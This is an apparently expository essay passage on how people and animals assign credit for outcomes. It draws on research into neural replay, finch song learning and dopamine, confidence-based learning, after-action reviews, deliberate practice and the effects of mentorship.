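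The brain systems that learn from immediate and delayed feedback partly overlap. *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning* found that the size of the striatum in children was related to how well they learned from both kinds of feedback. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* also found electrical signs of prediction errors with both.

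Memory of events can preserve a detail whose importance nobody recognised at the time, whereas a value function keeps only one number for each situation and discards the events behind it. In the second year of a project, a technician might tell the biologist that samples from one freezer look cloudy. The remark doesn't change her expectations, so it produces no prediction error. Three years later, when another laboratory fails to reproduce her finding, she may remember the cloudy samples.

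The brain also revisits events without deliberate effort. In replay, the patterns of brain activity that accompanied a series of events recur rapidly, often in reverse order after a reward. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* found that after people reached an outcome, their brain activity represented the situation they had just left, and that prediction errors triggered replay.

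Liu, Mattar and colleagues (2021) asked whether replay helps people learn about choices other than the one they have just made, in *Experience replay is associated with efficient nonlocal learning*. *Neural Replay in Representation, Learning and Planning* (Liu, 2020) describes the design. In each trial, the participant began at one of three starting points and chose between two paths, each a series of three pictures. All three starting points led to the same two endings, and the chance of a reward at each ending drifted over time. Anyone who got a reward at one ending therefore learned something about three paths, two of which they had not taken. A learner who relied only on the temporal-difference rule would have had to try those two paths to learn about them.

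The researchers measured the brain's magnetic fields and used a program trained to recognise the activity each picture evoked. After a reward, this activity ran backwards along paths other than the one the participant had just taken, at 160 milliseconds per step. This replay was associated with more efficient learning, and it was stronger for the paths that mattered most to later choices.

Liu breaks that importance down into need, which is how often the person will face the choice again, and gain, which is how much the new information will improve that choice. Multiplying the two gives a path's priority. The three starting points appeared on 17, 33 and 50 per cent of trials. If replaying a path from the most common one would improve each later choice there by 0.1 of a reward, its priority is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A path from the least common one that would improve each choice by 0.2 has a priority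 of 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034, so the brain should replay the first path before the second. The idea comes from *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, in which Mattar and Daw developed a theory to explain replay in animals.

In *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026) object that a brain could not know how useful an update would be before making it. In their model, each experience becomes linked to the context in which it happened, and rewarding or novel experiences form stronger links. During rest, an experience brings back its context, which brings back another experience, and so on. The model reproduces many known patterns of replay without calculating values. If the model is right, replay preserves memories, and people assign credit later, when they use them.

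Both accounts help to explain how an outcome can change someone's opinion of a choice other than the one they just made. But participants in Liu's experiment had learned all the paths in the laboratory, and the replay followed within moments of the reward. The strategist's situation is very different, because the contract was signed two years ago and the strategist probably has to recall it on purpose.

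### Giving credit to causes nobody saw

A person who knows how a task works can also assign credit to something they never observed. Scientists do this when they guess who wrote an anonymous referee's report and ask the next journal not to send the paper to that person.

Moran, Dayan and Dolan (2021) built a game around this kind of reasoning in *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment*. Forty participants memorised the favourite animal and favourite vegetable of four people. On each trial they chose one of two people and saw that person's animal and vegetable in turn, each with or without a £1 coin. Sometimes a curtain hid one item but left its coin visible. Suppose a participant chose a woman who liked monkeys and garlic, then saw a curtain with a coin, followed by garlic without one. The participant could infer that the curtain hid the monkey and credit the monkey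 with the coin.

The next trial might offer a man who also liked monkeys and a child who shared neither of the woman's favourites. Participants were more likely to choose the man if the monkey had come with a coin, and the effect was about as strong when the monkey had been behind the curtain as when they had seen it. When participants had to work out the hidden item, they learned less about the visible one, in this case the garlic, than they would have if both had been visible, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. This did not happen when the hidden item came second, perhaps because participants could work out what it was in advance.

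If this also happens at work, a manager who has just worked out a hidden cause of a failure may learn too little from the obvious cause.

Participants in this game knew exactly who liked what, because the experimenters had tested them until they made no mistakes. Nobody knows a market that well, and people often do badly even in simulated businesses where decisions have delayed effects. People can use a causal model to credit a decision made years ago directly, but if the model is wrong, they will credit the wrong decision just as quickly.

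### Firms that learn before they are paid

In an organisation, different people take the steps that lead to a result, and most of those steps earn nothing by themselves. A factory in a new country brings in no money until it has products, distributors and customers. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) modelled this kind of learning in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*. A rat in a T-maze makes one turn and either finds food or doesn't, whereas nearly every turn in a labyrinth only prepares for the next.

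The simulated organisation starts with no information about which positions in the labyrinth are valuable, so it wanders until it finds the payoff by chance. From then on it follows the temporal-difference rule, which moves credit back one position at a time. Its estimates of each position's value form a mental model of the task, which provides feedback on the current attempt before the payoff arrives.

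Denrell, Fang and Levinthal found that even partial knowledge of the labyrinth was valuable. To see why, suppose the payoff requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two options. A firm that guesses every time will succeed on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. If it can recognise the halfway point and knows the way from there, it has to guess only the first five choices and will succeed on average once in 2⁵ = 32 attempts.

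This knowledge is fragile when each person holds a different part of it. If the only manager who knows the seventh step leaves, the others know the first six steps but not how to continue. In the simulations, staff turnover seriously harmed near-term performance on such tasks. When a task's parts depend less on one another, turnover can be fairly harmless and may encourage people to try something new.

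Fang (2012) extended the idea in *Organizational Learning as Credit Assignment*, with a model and two laboratory experiments on people. Participants in a laboratory can work through a long series of steps to reach a payoff, but they can't spend years waiting for it. They can also repeat the task, whereas a firm enters a particular country for the first time only once and, like a first-time founder, has to get most of its mental model from elsewhere.

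### After-action reviews

People often recall and explain past events haphazardly, and some organisations try to make the process more systematic. The United States Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s for training exercises. The participants meet soon after an exercise and work through four questions:

1. What did we intend to happen?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why was there a difference?
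4. What should we keep doing, and what should we change next time?

If people agree on the facts before anyone offers an explanation, it is harder for them to pick the facts that suit their own explanation.

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, studied soldiers on a series of navigation exercises. After each day's training, one group reviewed only its failures, while the other reviewed both failures and successes. The second group improved more. At the start, soldiers in both groups explained their failures in more detail than their successes, presumably because people rarely ask why something went well. Reviewing successes also provides a comparison. If a squad rarely checked its map on the days it got lost, that doesn't explain much about why it got lost unless it checked more often on the days it didn't. This was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other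 ways.

Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief) and Factors That Influence Its Effectiveness*. The average improvement from these review meetings was large, at 0.79 standard deviations, which would take a typical performer to about the 79th percentile. Most of the evidence comes from training, however, where exercises end quickly and people get another chance at something similar. A strategist can hold the same kind of meeting after each stage of a market entry, but nobody will know yet whether the entry has succeeded.

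### Lessons from one failed launch

Suppose the strategist's company launches a water filter in a new country and withdraws it after a year. The strategist had put the chance of success at 60 per cent. A bare value signal gives an error of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and no indication of which decision was at fault. The company's records contain more information:

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Shops stocking the filter | 500 | 200 |
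| Filters sold per shop | 20 | 18 |
| Total filters sold | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| Buyers who bought a refill | 60% | 25% |

If all 500 shops had stocked the filter and sold 18 each, the total would have been 9,000, fairly close to the forecast. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from distribution. The contract paid the distributor by the case, which made small shops hardly worth a visit, so the next contract should pay for each new shop as well.

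The refill figures suggest a different problem. The company had planned to make its profit on refills, so the filter would probably have lost money even with perfect distribution. The refill rate was visible by the eighth month, four months before the company withdrew, so the strategist should look at it earlier next time.

After this one failure, the strategist should think worse of the product and the contract but perhaps no worse of the country. The strategist can judge each separately by using the intermediate measurements and some knowledge of how shops, sales and refills are connected.

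That knowledge may be wrong, because the 200 shops that took the filter may have been the most eager to sell it. If the other 300 would have sold only five each, full distribution would have brought total sales to 3,600 + 1,500 = 5,100, and the country was a poor choice after all. The sales records can't show what those 300 would have sold, but asking some of the shops that refused the filter might help.

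People can also draw the wrong lesson because they know the outcome. At the review, someone finds an email in which a regional manager advised against the launch, and it now seems obvious that the company should have listened. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Suppose that someone at the company objects to 80 per cent of the launches that fail and 70 per cent of those that succeed. If half of all launches fail, a launch that draws an objection has a 53 per cent chance of failing, compared with 50 per cent for launches overall. A team that reviews only failures will find an objection in 80 per cent of them. If it then cancels every launch that someone objects to, it will also cancel 70 per cent of the launches that would have succeeded.

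The launch may also have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If the strategist's 60 per cent estimate was accurate, four in ten such launches would fail even if the company chose them well.

The review could compare the forecast with the result only because someone wrote down the forecast before the launch. Otherwise, members of the team might sincerely remember expecting about 300 shops. A written forecast does less to prevent biased explanations. People who believed in the filter from the start can accept every number in the table and still blame the whole failure on the distributor.

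## Judging one's own work against an internal standard

Self-evaluation means comparing one's work with an internal standard, which might be a memory of someone else's work, a list of rules, or a feel for quality that one can't put into words. For example, a strategist can learn from a forecast made before a launch once the sales figures arrive, but until then has to judge plans and contracts by some idea of what good ones look like.

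Self-evaluation differs from confidence, which is how sure a person is that a judgement is right. It also differs from curiosity, at least in the sense many researchers now use, which is a motive to continue an activity because one is improving at it, or making what they call learning progress. A biologist who rereads her draft and finds the third paragraph muddled is evaluating it. She may be 90 per cent confident in that judgement or only 60. If her drafts have been improving quickly, she may want to write another, whether or not this one is good.

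### How a young finch teaches itself to sing

Birdsong provides the clearest evidence of how self-evaluation works. A male zebra finch learns one song by copying an adult tutor. It usually memorises the tutor's song by about 35 days of age, then sings thousands of rough versions until its own song settles at around 90 days. It gets no food reward for singing well, and it will practise even when no other bird can hear it.

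To learn this way, the bird has to compare what it sings with what it remembers. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, found a brain area that seems to help with this comparison. It receives signals from hearing areas and sends them to dopamine cells. They damaged this area in 17 young finches that had heard their tutors but had not yet begun to imitate them. The birds' singing sounded no different just after the operation, but as adults they copied their tutors' songs less accurately than their undamaged siblings did. Birds with damage to a neighbouring area copied normally.

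In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) recorded dopamine neurons in adult finches. While the finches sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over one syllable about half of the time, so that the bird heard a mistake it hadn't made. In 17 of the 125 neurons, firing fell by an average of 75 per cent just after a distorted syllable. When the distortion didn't come, firing rose by 77 per cent at the moment when it would have. Of the 14 neurons that they could trace to the brain area for song learning, 13 behaved like this. When the birds were silent and heard recordings of the same distorted and clean songs, the neurons responded equally to both. The difference in firing therefore depended on the bird singing, not on the sounds alone.

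The neurons also took account of how well the bird could expect to do. Give a clean syllable a quality of 1 and a distorted one a quality of 0. If the computer distorts a syllable half of the time, its expected quality is 0.5, so a clean rendition produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Gadagkar and colleagues tested this in ten birds by distorting one syllable about half of the time and another about a fifth of the time:

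| How often distorted | Predicted error, clean | Measured rise in firing | Predicted error, distorted | Measured fall in firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.5 | 67% | −0.5 | 59% |
| 20% | +0.2 | 22% | −0.8 | 63% |

The rises in firing fit the prediction well. The falls barely differ, perhaps because a neuron that already fires slowly has little room to fire less. Dopamine cells respond to missing food rewards in much the same way.

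In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) followed six young male finches as they learned 25 syllables between them, without the distortion used to create artificial mistakes in experiments on adult birds. They separated the birds from their families at about 47 days and recorded them from day 61 to day 100. They scored each rendition by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version, relative to the previous 11 attempts. After the best tenth of renditions, dopamine in the song-learning area rose for 24 of the 25 syllables. After the worst tenth, it fell for all 25. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song tended to change in the direction that had brought more dopamine. In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) also studied young finches, which practised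 alone in soundproof rooms. According to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds* (2025), the birds' dopamine rose when they sang skilfully.

Because the bird compares each rendition with its recent attempts, one good enough to raise dopamine at day 65 could lower it at day 85. The bird's goal stays the same, but it comes to expect more of itself.

Kasdin and colleagues measured quality against the song each bird ended up singing, not against its tutor's, so a signal that steered a bird towards a poor copy would produce much the same pattern. They did find that when a bird was adding a feature of its tutor's syllable to its own, renditions with the feature came with more dopamine than those without it. They did not raise or lower dopamine themselves, so they could not show that it caused the learning. In adult finches, other researchers have raised a syllable's pitch by triggering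 dopamine release after high-pitched renditions.

Finches seem to need dopamine even to maintain a song they have already learned. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) blocked dopamine signals at the start of song sequences in adult finches, and the birds' songs gradually deteriorated. However, this dopamine may help the bird begin singing rather than signal how well it sang.

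### A memory that can also mark the work

The bird's brain must store the song in a form that it can use to grade new attempts. In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) propose that one circuit could both store the song and grade the attempts. While the young bird listens to its tutor, the song excites neurons in a hearing area, and a signal from another area marks each moment in the song. Inhibition grows wherever the song excites the neurons, until it cancels almost all of the excitation. When the bird later sings the right sound at the right moment, excitation and inhibition balance and the neurons stay fairly quiet. If it sings the wrong sound, the two don't balance, and the remaining activity serves as the error signal.

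Suppose the tutor's note excites a neuron by 5 units, and the circuit learns to inhibit the neuron by 5 at that moment in the song. A rendition that excites the neuron by 5 then leaves an error of 0, and one that excites it by 7 leaves an error of 2. The strengths of the inhibitory connections store the song, so the circuit needs no separate recording of it.

In the simulations, the circuit first became more sensitive to errors of all kinds, then came to respond least to the tutor's song. Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches, made while noise disrupted their singing and after they were deafened. A version that learned through inhibitory neurons matched the recordings best. Its error signal was good enough to train a simple program to reproduce a tutor's song. Because the recordings came from adults, they don't show such a circuit forming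 while a young bird listens.

In both the model and the bird, the standard comes from a tutor. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that blocked dopamine signals in one song area while young birds were being tutored. The birds failed to copy the song, although they could practise afterwards. Continued contact with a tutor also seems to help. In *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation*, finches that stayed with their tutor or met him again scored 65 for similarity to his song, compared with 52 for finches whose tutoring began after day 45 and 48 for those that heard only recordings. The late starters also had less time to learn, so the difference isn't due to contact alone.

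A finch could use this mechanism to learn a bad song as efficiently as a good one, because the mechanism doesn't assess whether the tutor's song is worth copying.

### When confidence teaches and when it only grows

People often have to learn without a standard as exact as a memorised song. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* gives the example of a radiologist, who cannot know for certain whether a suspicious patch is a tumour until after surgery. But the radiologist does feel surer about some scans than others.

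In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can learn from their own sense of confidence. They showed 29 women faint striped patches and asked them which way each patch was tilted and how sure they were, but never told them whether they were right. The women still improved, with the contrast they needed to get about 80 per cent right falling from 8.6 to 7.7 per cent during training. The improvement applied only to the orientation they had practised, and it was still detectable ten weeks later.

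The researchers explain this with a confidence prediction error, the difference between how sure a person is now and how sure they usually are. If a woman's usual confidence is 50 out of 100 and her confidence about this patch is 70, the error is +20, and the brain strengthens the connections that led to her judgement. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum rose and fell with this error. Women whose left ventral striatum tracked the error more strongly also improved more, with a correlation of 0.40, which accounts for about 16 per cent of the differences in improvement. The correlation on the right side was weaker and not statistically reliable.

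These women could learn from their own confidence because they were right more often when they felt surer. Strengthening whatever led to a confident judgement therefore mostly meant strengthening what led to a correct one.

In *The value of confidence* (Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues, 2022), 64 people learned by trial and error which of five unfamiliar stimuli paid the most money. The experimenters then hid the results for 5 to 15 choices, though these choices still earned money. Meanwhile, people's accuracy did not change, but their confidence rose. Their choices also tended to become more consistent, though the evidence for this was weaker. When the results came back, people remained slightly more confident than in blocks without the gap (0.58 versus 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1).

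In the model that fitted best, each hidden result changes the value of the chosen option:

value ← value + γ × (confidence − usual confidence)

Here γ sets how strongly confidence affects value. With γ = 1, someone whose confidence is usually 5 out of 10 and is now 7 raises the value of their choice by 2, even though they have learned nothing new about it. The higher value makes the next choice easier, which raises confidence again. Ptasczynski and colleagues warn that rival models of self-reinforcement make very similar predictions. People's direct ratings of the stimuli also did not change significantly.

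The results probably differed because every striped patch gave the women new evidence, whereas people had nothing to learn from when results were hidden. Confidence can draw attention to good information in the work, but only if the work contains some. A strategist who rereads the same plan every month may become more confident in it just because they keep choosing it.

People also use confidence when they could rely on results. In *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals*, Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides (2024) had 23 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and bet on their answers. The researchers revealed the result on a random half of trials. After trials with hidden results, people were more likely to repeat their answer to the same kind of stimulus if they had bet on it. The model that best described their learning used confidence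 on every trial, including those with results. People's own confidence may therefore keep shaping their behaviour after they receive outside feedback.

### Progress as a reason to keep going

A person also has to decide what to practise, and learning progress can guide that choice. If someone's score on a task rises from 60 to 75 per cent, their progress is 15 percentage points. Progress is zero on a task they have already mastered or will never master, so a learner who follows progress will leave both kinds of task.

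*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) studied how 382 people chose what to practise in an online game. Players guessed which foods monsters liked and found out at once whether they were right. For 250 turns, they could choose freely among four families of monsters. Three families' preferences followed rules that differed in difficulty, and the fourth's were random. The models that best predicted people's choices included learning progress as well as current performance.

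Some players kept choosing the random family of tasks even though they could make no progress on it. Players told to learn as much as they could for a test spent 37 per cent of their turns on it, compared with 23 per cent for players free to do as they liked. The first group still learned more overall, with 88 of 196 mastering all three learnable families, against 52 of 186 in the other group. Trying hard to learn evidently drew people towards the task they were worst at. A biologist may be drawn in the same way to a question that current instruments can't answer.

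Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that adults were more likely to stay with an activity when they were making more progress in it. Poli and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* that four-year-olds also preferred activities that offered more progress, and that those with a stronger preference learned better.

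On long projects, people often need to sense progress before their performance improves. Someone trying every combination on a lock fails until the last one, but each failure leaves fewer to try. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues had 175 people choose which potions to learn to brew. Some recipes had 24 possible sequences of ingredients. After 18 different sequences have failed, only a quarter remain, even though the person has not yet succeeded. This hidden progress explained people's choices better than changes in their success rate did.

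The biologist makes similar progress when she rules out explanations one at a time. But if the true explanation isn't on her list, she will feel she is making just as much progress until she rules out the last one.

### How well people know their own ability

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses comparing people's ratings of their own ability with their measured performance, and found an average correlation of 0.29. If ratings and performance both follow bell curves, then when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating is better about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Ratings matched performance more closely for specific abilities than for broad ones, and for tasks that were simple, familiar and objectively scored. Choosing research problems and running an organisation have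 few of those features.

Professional training doesn't reliably teach people to judge themselves accurately. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis et al., 2006) reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' self-assessments and outside measures. Thirteen showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relationship. In several studies, the doctors who judged themselves least accurately were the least skilled or the most confident.

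Most of this research examines whether people who rate themselves highly are better than other people. To learn from self-evaluation, a person instead needs to know which of their own attempts was better. A manager who overrates every meeting by three points out of ten can still tell which of two meetings went better. It is also possible for a manager to know exactly where they rank among their colleagues without knowing what to change. A correlation of 0.29 is therefore compatible with useful self-evaluation, but it gives little reason to trust a person's opinion of their overall ability.

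Doing a task can help people judge their own performance, even without feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, one group got no feedback in a memory task. Beforehand, they expected to get 47 per cent right without reminders, but they got 65 per cent. Afterwards, their estimate was 59 per cent. Individuals' errors, whether too high or too low, fell from an average of 26 percentage points to 16. People presumably noticed how often they forgot things. A strategist gets no such clue from individual decisions, because months after making one, they may still not know whether it has failed.

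Lopsided feedback can also distort self-assessment. *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* found that feedback skewed towards praise or criticism shifted people's overall confidence. After mostly negative feedback, people also described themselves less positively, but mostly positive feedback brought no matching improvement.

### Deliberate practice

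A teacher who designs a student's practice can improve both the skill and the standard the student judges it by. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, used the term deliberate practice for activities designed specifically to improve performance. In music, a teacher typically picks out a weakness, sets an exercise and hears the result a week later. The student works alone between lessons, so most of the feedback is self-generated, but the teacher keeps adjusting the student's standard.

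Ericsson and colleagues asked student violinists in Berlin to estimate from memory how much they had practised over their lives. By their estimates, the best group had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18, the good group for 5,301, and a group training to be music teachers for 3,420. Practice may not have caused all of the difference in skill, because talented children may enjoy practising more.

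*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) reviewed 88 studies. The amount of practice accounted for 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions. A later correction changed the figures slightly. Practice accounted for 24 per cent of the differences in predictable activities and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones, and a strategist's work is nearer the unpredictable end.

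Ericsson objected that many of these studies counted activities that weren't deliberate practice, because no teacher had designed them or given individual feedback. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reanalysed only the studies that came closer to the definition and put the figure at 29 per cent, or 61 per cent after allowing for unreliable measurement. The figure depends heavily on the definition, and a strict one risks circularity, because if practice counts as deliberate only when it works, no study could show that deliberate practice fails.

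Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study with interviewers who didn't know which group each student belonged to. Practice accounted for 26 per cent of the differences in skill, compared with 48 per cent in the original data, and the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones. Practice designed by teachers explained no more of the differences than practice students designed themselves. This is evidence against Ericsson's stricter definition, but it doesn't show that musicians can do without teachers, because all the students had been taking lessons for years.

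The dispute leaves very little evidence either way for professions. *Peak* (2016), by Ericsson and Pool, lists business managers among the workers whose fields lack the objective criteria that deliberate practice requires. The figure of less than 1 per cent may therefore mean that hardly any managers have had the kind of practice that violinists get, so it doesn't prove that managers can't improve through practice.

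### A researcher with a consistent but mistaken standard

Suppose the biologist trained under a supervisor who taught her that good results are clean ones. She drops awkward samples, prefers measurements that agree, and picks questions with clear-cut answers. Her standard is consistent, so she would give the same pilot experiment the same mark next month. Over five years, her average mark for her own pilots rises from 5 out of 10 to 8, while the share of her findings that other laboratories can reproduce stays at 50 per cent.

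She has every internal sign of getting better. Each pilot cleaner than her recent ones produces a positive prediction error and raises her confidence. Her learning progress is steady too, so she keeps going. She could check whether her surprises average to zero, as they would for a learner with accurate values, but that won't help if the final result she compares with her expectations is a mark she gave herself.

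In *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) fitted adult Bengalese finches with tiny headphones that made their own singing sound a semitone too high or too low. Over two weeks, birds with normal dopamine compensated by shifting their pitch in the opposite direction, so their actual song moved further from the correct pitch as the song they heard moved closer to it. Birds with depleted dopamine were much worse at adjusting. A better learner can therefore make larger errors when its perception of its own work is biased.

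Once the headphones stopped shifting the pitch, normal birds usually returned to their original pitch because they could hear the mistake. The biologist needs evidence that doesn't depend on her taste for clean results. A colleague trained by the same supervisor may share that taste, but another laboratory can repeat her experiment and find out whether the result holds. Before it does, she should write down which results she expects to hold up, and she should include some messier ones. If half of the clean results and half of the messy ones hold up, cleanness doesn't help her predict which findings will last. A general remark that her work is good or bad would change her confidence without showing her which part of her standard to change.

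She might not need many such tests. Suppose she believes that 80 per cent of her findings would hold up, but only 50 per cent would. If other laboratories repeat 17 of her experiments and she gives up her belief when ten or fewer hold up, she has an 83 per cent chance of discovering her mistake. If her belief is true, she has about a 4 per cent chance of giving it up. At four repetitions a year, the test would take just over four years. A smaller mistake would take much longer to find: if the true figure were 70 per cent, she would need about 110 repetitions, or more than 27 years at that rate.

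With four outside results in a 48-week working year, she would get one for every twelve of her own weekly judgements. No experiment has established the right ratio for a career. In gymnastics, *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning* found benefits from occasional feedback and from feedback that learners requested, but *Effect of Self-Controlled Feedback on Motor Learning* notes that other studies have found little or no advantage in letting learners choose. Gymnasts can also feel a bad landing at once, while the biologist has no such immediate sign that her question is bad, so the work she could lose to a mistake depends on how much she commits to between checks. An outside test matters most before she chooses her next five-year project, and she can rely on her own judgement for small daily decisions. She should also fix the schedule in advance.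 If she asks for a test only when she has doubts, she will rarely test her cleanest results, which her standard is most likely to overrate.

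## Feedback from people who have already seen the outcomes

Another laboratory may need months to repeat one of the biologist's experiments, and it can't test a question she hasn't started working on. A mentor who has watched thirty projects succeed or fail can read her plan in an afternoon and tell her which of those projects it resembles. Some of what the mentor knows may come from projects they only heard about from an earlier generation of scientists.

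### What a mentor can pass on

A mentor can demonstrate the work, for instance by giving up a favourite hypothesis in front of the laboratory after one bad control. A mentor can also judge unfinished work ("don't run this pilot") and explain why ("the test can't tell your two explanations apart"), or sponsor a pupil by recommending her for a job, introducing her to an editor or nominating her for a prize.

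The verdict might save the biologist a year even if she learns nothing from it. If she also hears the reason, she might be able to reject the next such pilot herself. Sponsorship can improve her career without improving her judgement, so a successful career under a famous mentor is poor evidence that the mentor taught her anything.

Famous mentors also get to choose their students. Suppose mentors have no effect, and 20 per cent of talented students eventually win a prize, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. If 80 per cent of a famous mentor's students are talented, 17 per cent of them will win one (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5). If only 20 per cent of an ordinary mentor's students are talented, 8 per cent will (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). The famous mentor's students win prizes at about twice the rate, even though the mentor made no difference.

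### The students of successful scientists

In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) followed 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 and counted how many students each went on to train. Mathematicians with more students also tended to publish more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained far more students than other mathematicians, so the count, though an odd measure of success, tracks more familiar ones. The researchers estimated how many students each mathematician would have by chance by shuffling students among mentors 1,000 times.

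For mentors who trained ten or more students, the students they took on in the first third of their careers went on to train 29 per cent more students than expected, while those from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people trained 37 per cent more than expected, regardless of when they graduated.

If mentors were useful mainly because of the outcomes they had seen, their last students should have done best. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy mentors may have spent less time on each student as the mentors got older, or that ambitious students may have sought them out early. Either could hide a real benefit of experience. The number of students a person trains is also a poor measure of the quality of their judgement, so this result is only a reason for doubt.

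*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) uses matching to try to deal with selection. Its data cover 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compares mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who never won one but had the same record up to that point, on 11 measures such as citations, number of students and the rank of their university. If students choose mentors by their record, both kinds of mentor should attract equally able students. The future prizewinners presumably had some extra skill, but they had not yet won a prize that would show it to students.

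In the raw data, their students were about five times as likely to win a prize. In regressions on the matched groups that also controlled for factors such as the student's own citations, the ratio fell to 2.1 for prizes and 1.4 for election to the National Academy of Sciences. The paper's summary reports a two- to fourfold rise, which is more than most of these matched estimates support. But a good mentor might well improve a student's citations, so controlling for them could hide part of the benefit.

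Selection alone could produce a ratio of 2.1, but in the invented example above, that required a huge difference in talent. Ma and colleagues found no sign of such a difference. The two groups of students got their first jobs at universities of similar rank. For about ten years, the students of future prizewinners were cited less than the others, at 28 citations a year against 37, before overtaking them.

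Some selection may remain, because students can notice things about a mentor that don't appear in a publication record. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis* describes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, most of whom had been quite selective in choosing a mentor. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won.

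Sponsorship is harder to rule out. The similar first jobs count against the idea that future prizewinners simply placed their students better. But a mentor who has won a prize can nominate former students for one, and limiting the sample to students who graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize doesn't remove that advantage.

The best evidence that these mentors taught something is that students did better if they worked on topics unlike their mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues think mentors pass on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down, such as selecting a problem or framing a question. A biologist could use these skills on a new topic, where she would benefit less from the popularity of her mentor's topic. However, the study didn't measure tacit knowledge, and people who already have good judgement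 may be quicker to leave their mentor's topic.

The timing of mentoring may also matter. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut et al., 2018) found that, among 18,856 biomedical researchers, postdoctoral mentors mattered more to the researchers' success than doctoral mentors. But by the postdoctoral stage, researchers have a record of their own, which makes it easier for good mentors to pick the best of them.

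### Students who lost their professors

In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors. The dismissals provide a cleaner test because they took good mentors away from some students for reasons that had nothing to do with the students. Waldinger (2010) traced the effects on mathematics in *Quality Matters*. About 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors had lost their posts by the end of 1934. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many departments lost nobody.

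Waldinger had records of all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compared how results changed in different departments. As an invented example, suppose the share of students publishing their dissertation in a top journal falls from 40 to 25 per cent in a department that lost its best professors, and from 20 to 18 per cent in one that lost nobody. The dismissals then account for 13 points, the difference between a fall of 15 and a fall of 2. Because the comparison is between changes, it isn't distorted by the fact that Göttingen had always attracted strong students. Average quality rose in some departments, because the professors they lost had weaker research records than those who stayed.

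Waldinger found that a department's quality, measured by how often other researchers cited its professors, had large effects on its students. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24 per cent. It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points, from an average of 19 per cent, and added 6.3 lifetime citations to an average of 11.

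This is strong evidence that good professors caused their students to do better, but much weaker evidence of how they did it. As Waldinger says, a better university provides both skills and contacts, and a student whose supervisor had fled to America lost both. According to Times Higher Education, the students of highly cited professors suffered the most damage to their careers, and having fewer professors did not fully explain it. But highly cited professors may write the most influential references as well as give the best advice.

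*Peer Effects in Science*, which used the same dismissals, found that the quality of the local department made no difference to how much established professors produced. The paper's explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university, which suggests that students benefited at least partly from contacts. They may also have learned things their professors already knew.

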